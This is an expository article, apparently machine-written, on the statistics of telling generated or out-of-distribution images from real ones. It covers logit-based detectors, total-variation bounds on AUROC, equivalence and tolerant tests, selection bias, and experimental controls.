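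Detectors that use logits have the same problem. On one class of striped textures, every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance, because the network's confidence was as high on stripes as on ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks, MSP, MLS, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the usual threshold. A language model that sorted sentence pairs with 96.3% accuracy accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other text collections.

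They argue that distance-based detectors, like uncertainty scores, measure the wrong thing, because they consider only how far an input's features are from the training features. Whether an input came from another source depends on the ratio of its probability density under that source to its density under the training source. A perfect model of the training source gives only the denominator.

In a one-dimensional example, the training data and the OOD data are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. An exact model of the training data ranks inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the training data far to the left ranks inputs from low to high, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92, the best any detector can achieve here. The wrong model does better because its ranking happens to match the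 direction in which the OOD data are shifted.

The argument goes too far when applied to detecting new classes. A detector can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as long as its results usually agree with the right answer. MLS separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of 95.3% on one of BROAD's networks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on many more classes generally helps. Their ideal also requires knowledge of the other source, which someone who deploys a classifier seldom has.

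The criticism is much more damaging for generated images. A network's difficulty in assigning a label is a fair sign that an image shows an unknown animal, but a poor sign that an image of a dog is synthetic. A lack of training samples is also no excuse here, because a researcher who compares a generator with real photographs has samples of both and can train on them.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors fitted only to familiar data with a linear classifier that also had labelled OOD examples, in 19 settings with seven data sets and three network designs. The linear classifier had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. Balachandran calls this result complementary to that of Li and colleagues. In the hardest case, where the unfamiliar class was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60,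 which looks like chance or little better, while the linear classifier had 0.88.

### The best possible detector

Balachandran's classifier could tell generated samples from real ones where the other detectors failed. In principle a better detector might always exist, but the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions limits how well any detector could do.

At any threshold, the images that a detector accepts form an event, so the event's probabilities under the two sources can't differ by more than TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses this inequality for text, where it means that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve therefore stays below the line FPR + TV, and it also stays below 1. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) gives the integral of this limit, which consists of a sloping part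 up to an FPR of 1 − TV and a flat part after it:

AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) state this bound for machine-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and note that it holds for any two distributions. The best detector reaches the bound when a share TV of real images could never come from the generator, a share TV of generated images could never come from a camera, and the two sources are otherwise identical. It then ranks a real and a generated image correctly every time, except when both come from the shared part, where it is right half the time.

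There is also a floor for the best detector. Let A be the event for which the two probabilities differ most, so that real images fall in A more often than generated ones by exactly TV. Give every image in A a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0. Counting ties as half a win, this crude detector has an AUROC of

1/2 + (P(A) − Q(A))/2 = 1/2 + TV/2,

where P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of real and generated images in A. The best detector does at least as well.

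| TV | Best detector's AUROC is at least | No detector's AUROC exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, quote a similar pair of bounds with a slightly looser upper bound. In one of their simulations, TV was about 0.69 and the best AUROC was about 0.95, almost exactly the upper bound for that TV. For the two normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 2, the best AUROC is closer to the lower bound. It is 0.70, which comes from ranking the scores by how close they are to zero.

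Rearranging the ceiling on AUROC gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). This holds for any detector, so a true AUROC of 0.60 implies that TV is at least about 0.11. Rearranging the floor gives TV ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1, but only for the AUROC of the best possible detector. If a detector isn't known to be the best possible one, an AUROC of exactly 0.5 is compatible with any TV from 0 to 1. The invented classifier is an extreme case because it gives the real and the generated dog the same logits, even though the third feature separates them.

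*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the ceiling as the AUROC that the best detector actually reaches, which can understate the difference between two sources. Suppose that 55% of real images and 45% of generated ones fall in some region, and that the sources are otherwise alike. The TV is then 0.10 and the best AUROC is 0.55, but treating 0.55 as the ceiling would give a TV of only about 0.05. The paper also applies the formula to batches of text, whose TV grows with the number of texts in the batch.

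In general, data can't put an upper limit on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images unless the best detector is known. Suppose a generator adjusts each picture slightly so that a secret function of its pixels always gives an even number, whereas real photographs give an odd number half the time. Anyone who knows the function can separate the sources with an AUROC of at least 0.75, and TV is at least 0.5. Someone who doesn't know it could train classifiers for years without finding a difference.

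Hore and Barber (2026) prove a general version of this in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. If a 95% upper confidence limit on TV is valid for all possible distributions, then for continuous distributions it must equal 1, the largest value TV can take, at least 95% of the time, even if the two sources are identical. This is because samples from continuous sources never repeat, so no finite number of them can rule out two sources with no values in common. Lower limits are much easier to get, because any event that separates the samples provides one.

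Digital images are discrete, but they have so many possible values that this hardly helps. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, for sources with K possible values, even distinguishing a TV of 0 from a fixed positive value takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples. A CIFAR-10-sized image has 256^3,072 possible values, so the required number of samples would have more than 4,900 digits.

### Indistinguishable to which detectors

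Since no experiment can rule out every detector, a claim of indistinguishability has to specify which detectors it covers. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, build this into a definition. They study predictions such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. One can use the predicted probabilities to draw simulated outcomes and ask whether an algorithm can tell these from the real ones. A predictor passes for a family of algorithms and a tolerance ε if, for every algorithm A in the family,

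|Pr[A outputs 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A outputs 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

In one example, half of all people are certain to have an outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can tell who belongs to which half. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong about every person.

The same definition works for images if A accepts or rejects a picture. If the family contains every possible rule, the smallest ε that works is TV. For smaller families, it can be much lower. For the normal scores with standard deviations 1 and 2, detectors with a single threshold reach a gap of at most 0.16, so they cannot distinguish the sources at a tolerance of 0.2. A detector that accepts scores between two limits reaches a gap of 0.32, which exceeds that tolerance.

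Dwork and colleagues also vary how much the algorithm may learn about the predictor. It may see only people's outcomes, see the predictions for those people as well, query the predictor about anyone, or read the predictor's full code. Under plausible assumptions about computation, they show that withstanding the last two kinds of access can require a far more complex predictor, and they use this to argue that auditors of risk scores used in courts should be able to query them. Access matters similarly for generated images, because having the generator allows tests of an image that are impossible with only a folder of its output.

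Assuming that the sources belong to a limited family also makes it possible again to put an upper limit on the TV between them. In *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, Shi, Wang and Ma (2026) ask when data can show whether two sources are closer than one benchmark or further apart than another. Each benchmark is a curve giving the lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate, and a limit on TV corresponds to one such curve. With no assumptions about the sources, no test does better than a coin toss in the worst case.

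Testing becomes possible if the best rules for separating the sources all belong to a family with a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the family's rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Rules with a single threshold on one score have a low VC dimension, while a family that can pick out any set of images has an infinite one. If the VC dimension is infinite, the sources could differ only on an unknown subset of images that the sample barely covers, which Shi and colleagues compare to a needle in a haystack.

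For single thresholds on one score, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the measured acceptance rates can be from the true ones at all thresholds at once. With 1,000 images from each source and 95% confidence for both sources together, the limit is 0.047 per source. The true gap between the acceptance rates of real and generated images is therefore at most 0.094 more than the largest measured gap. With 10,000 images from each source, it is at most 0.030 more, so a researcher whose largest measured gap was 0.02 could report that no threshold on MLS separates the sources by more than 0.05. To limit the TV of the scores as well, she would have to assume that a single threshold is the best rule, which is false for the scores with standard deviations 1 and 2.

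### Images chosen with the same score

A chance-level result is almost no evidence that a score can't tell generated images from real ones if someone used that score to choose or tune the generated images. Suppose real scores are normal with mean 0.5, generated scores are normal with mean 0, and both have standard deviation 1. The AUROC is 0.64. If the researcher generates two images for each one she needs and keeps the one with the higher score, the AUROC falls to 0.48.

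Selecting generated pictures by their score doesn't improve the generator or change the pictures that remain. Any artefacts that don't affect the score are as common as before, and a classifier trained on raw pixels would find them about as easily. Anyone who selected pictures by the score, or trained a generator against it, would expect a result near chance whether or not the generated and real pictures are alike, so the result doesn't help to decide whether they are.

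A team can select for a chance-level result without intending to, by trying several prompts and settings, checking the AUROC each time, and reporting the version closest to 0.5. Some of that closeness is luck, which a new batch of images from the same settings would reveal. The rest is real but may not hold for other detection scores. A detector that wasn't used to choose the prompts and settings is a better test, which is why Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a new classifier instead of reusing the discriminator from their GANs.

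### What a high AUROC proves

A positive result supports a much stronger conclusion than a chance-level one. If the AUROC is reliably different from 0.5, in either direction, the two sets of images come from different distributions, and the inequality for TV gives a lower bound on how much they differ. This holds even if the detector is poor, provided that the samples are independent and, if the researcher trained the detector on the two sources, that the test images were not used in training.

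A positive result doesn't identify the cause of the difference, which may be compression or the choice of real photographs. It also doesn't show that anyone can classify single images. Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, found researchers drawing this second conclusion from a well-publicised psychology experiment. Participants watched interrogations of suspects, some of whom were lying. They then sorted words like "honest" and "deceitful" while pictures of the suspects flashed by too briefly to notice. People were slightly faster when the word matched the suspect, and the original researchers concluded that people detect lies accurately without being aware of it.

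The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was only 4.4 milliseconds, while reaction times typically varied by 146.5 milliseconds. When Franz and von Luxburg used the reaction times to tell matching trials from non-matching ones, one classifier was right 50.6% of the time and another 49.3%. Even when they chose the best threshold for each person with hindsight, accuracy was only about 54%. The significant result showed that people's brains had processed some information about the suspects, but not that the information was enough to be useful.

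### Testing for closeness

An ordinary two-sample test can't establish that two sources are similar, because it assumes they are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. A generator and a camera are also very unlikely to produce exactly the same distribution, so the test will reject equality with enough images and fail to reject it with too few, whether or not the difference matters.

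Equivalence tests reverse the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the sources differ by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they differ by less. The simplest version, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference is smaller than the margin in each direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

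Suppose the researcher decides that an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53 is close enough to chance. The table shows how often the test would confirm that the AUROC is in this range if the two score distributions were equal, making the true AUROC exactly 0.5.

| Images from each source | 90% interval extends by | Chance of confirming closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.048 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.030 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 50% |
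| 2,000 | 0.015 | 90% |

So the experiment with 200 dog pictures from each source could not have supported her conclusion, whatever AUROC it gave. The right margin also depends on the use. An AUROC of 0.53 is negligible for judging one picture, but not for comparing batches of 1,000.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops equivalence tests that compare whole distributions, not just one average. The tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between the two sources' averages over a family of functions. The sources count as close if the measured MMD is far enough below the margin. One version of the test uses a normal approximation and finds closeness too often when the margin is small. Another uses resampling, which controls this error better but misses more cases where the sources really are close.

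Liu and Gandy also offer a way to choose the margin from the data, as the smallest one the test could confirm with a given power. This margin reflects what the sample can establish, but because it depends on the sample size, it may be far too wide for the purpose at hand. The choice of measure also matters. Two sources can be close in MMD and still have a TV of 0.5 or more, as with the secret even numbers, because a family of smooth functions may hardly respond to such a pattern.

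Hore and Barber's alternative stays closer to TV. They add the same kind of random noise to the samples from both sources and measure the TV between the noisy versions, called blurred TV. It has valid upper and lower confidence limits without any assumptions about the sources. In their example, two normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1 have a TV of 0.68. Adding normal noise with standard deviation 1 reduces this to 0.52, and noise with standard deviation 3 reduces it to 0.25. More noise makes the certificate easier to obtain but hides the fine differences that many detectors of generated images use. The limits also become less useful when the data have many dimensions relative to the number of samples, unless the data vary in only a few of them.

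Tolerant tests are easy to confuse with equivalence tests because both allow a small difference between the sources. But the null hypothesis of a tolerant test is that the sources are close, so it can show only that the difference is larger than the tolerance. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) places the difficulty of tolerant testing between that of testing exact equality and that of estimating the distance.

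Chen and Lei's method belongs to this group. They evaluate a classifier by drawing a random label for each image from the classifier's predicted probabilities, then training a second classifier to tell the drawn labels from the true ones. The second classifier's AUROC, minus 0.5 and a margin for sampling error, gives a lower confidence limit on how far the predicted label distribution is from the true one.

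On MNIST's handwritten digits, a random forest and XGBoost were both 95% accurate, but the lower limits were 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost. Chen and Lei conclude that XGBoost fits the data better, which is plausible, but a low lower limit can also mean that the second classifier was weak. It was itself an XGBoost model, which may be poor at detecting XGBoost's mistakes.

### Controls

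Statistical margins account for sampling error, but it takes controls to show whether the detector could find the difference and whether the experiment was sound.

The simplest baseline compares real images with other real images. Two random halves of the same collection should give an AUROC near 0.5, and if they don't, something is wrong with the sampling or the score. Comparing two separate collections of real photographs shows how much the score varies between sources for reasons unrelated to generation. Ganguly and colleagues' AUROC of 0.59 between ImageNet and its later imitation is an example.

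Results well below 0.5 also need checking before anyone interprets them. Balachandran tested a detector that measures how much a network's output changes when parts of the network are switched off. On scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, its AUROC was 0.326. But memos were one of the network's training classes, and the same training memos were in the detector's reference data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. The table shows the results after Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the networks.

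| Method | AUROC, memos in the training data | AUROC, memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector based on switched-off parts | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier with labelled examples of both | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Someone who ran only the Mahalanobis detector would have seen 0.555 and might have concluded that memos are hard to tell from other documents. Balachandran found the mistake because the linear classifier separated them perfectly. A related error could affect generated images if the generator copies photographs that are also in the detector's reference set.

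A second control tests the detector on a difference it should catch. When Balachandran replaced the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, the same detector's AUROC rose to 0.936, so the detector worked. For generated images, the researcher could use pictures from an older generator, or compressed or blurred real photographs. If the detector is at chance on these too, she cannot infer from its failure on the new generator how realistic the new pictures are.

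She can also estimate the smallest difference her experiment could detect by mixing pictures from an old generator into a real set and comparing it with another real set. If the old generator's pictures have an AUROC of 0.90 against real ones, replacing a tenth of the set with them should give 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.54. With 1,000 images in each set, that is about three standard deviations from chance, so she would probably detect it. Replacing one in fifty would give 0.508, which she would almost certainly miss. The old generator's pictures should differ from real ones in roughly the way she suspects the new ones do. Otherwise the control shows only that the detector can find a different kind of difference.

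A trained classifier is the most important addition, because it can use differences that a fixed score ignores. To avoid losing half the data to training, Chen and Lei divide the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four. In their simulations this had more power than a single split. If the trained classifier is also near chance, and if it finds the known difference with the same number of images, the researcher has good evidence about the differences this kind of classifier can learn.

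The evidence covers only the generators used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class of "other" images, which included cups and skyscrapers. The network then correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

The researcher should repeat the comparison with features from several networks and with the raw pixels. Xu and colleagues, for example, got near-chance results with CLIP but not with newer models. Testing for a difference in ten feature spaces at the 5% level can raise the risk of at least one false alarm to about 40%, so she needs a stricter threshold for each test. To claim closeness in all ten, she needs no such correction, but all ten confidence intervals must lie within the margin.
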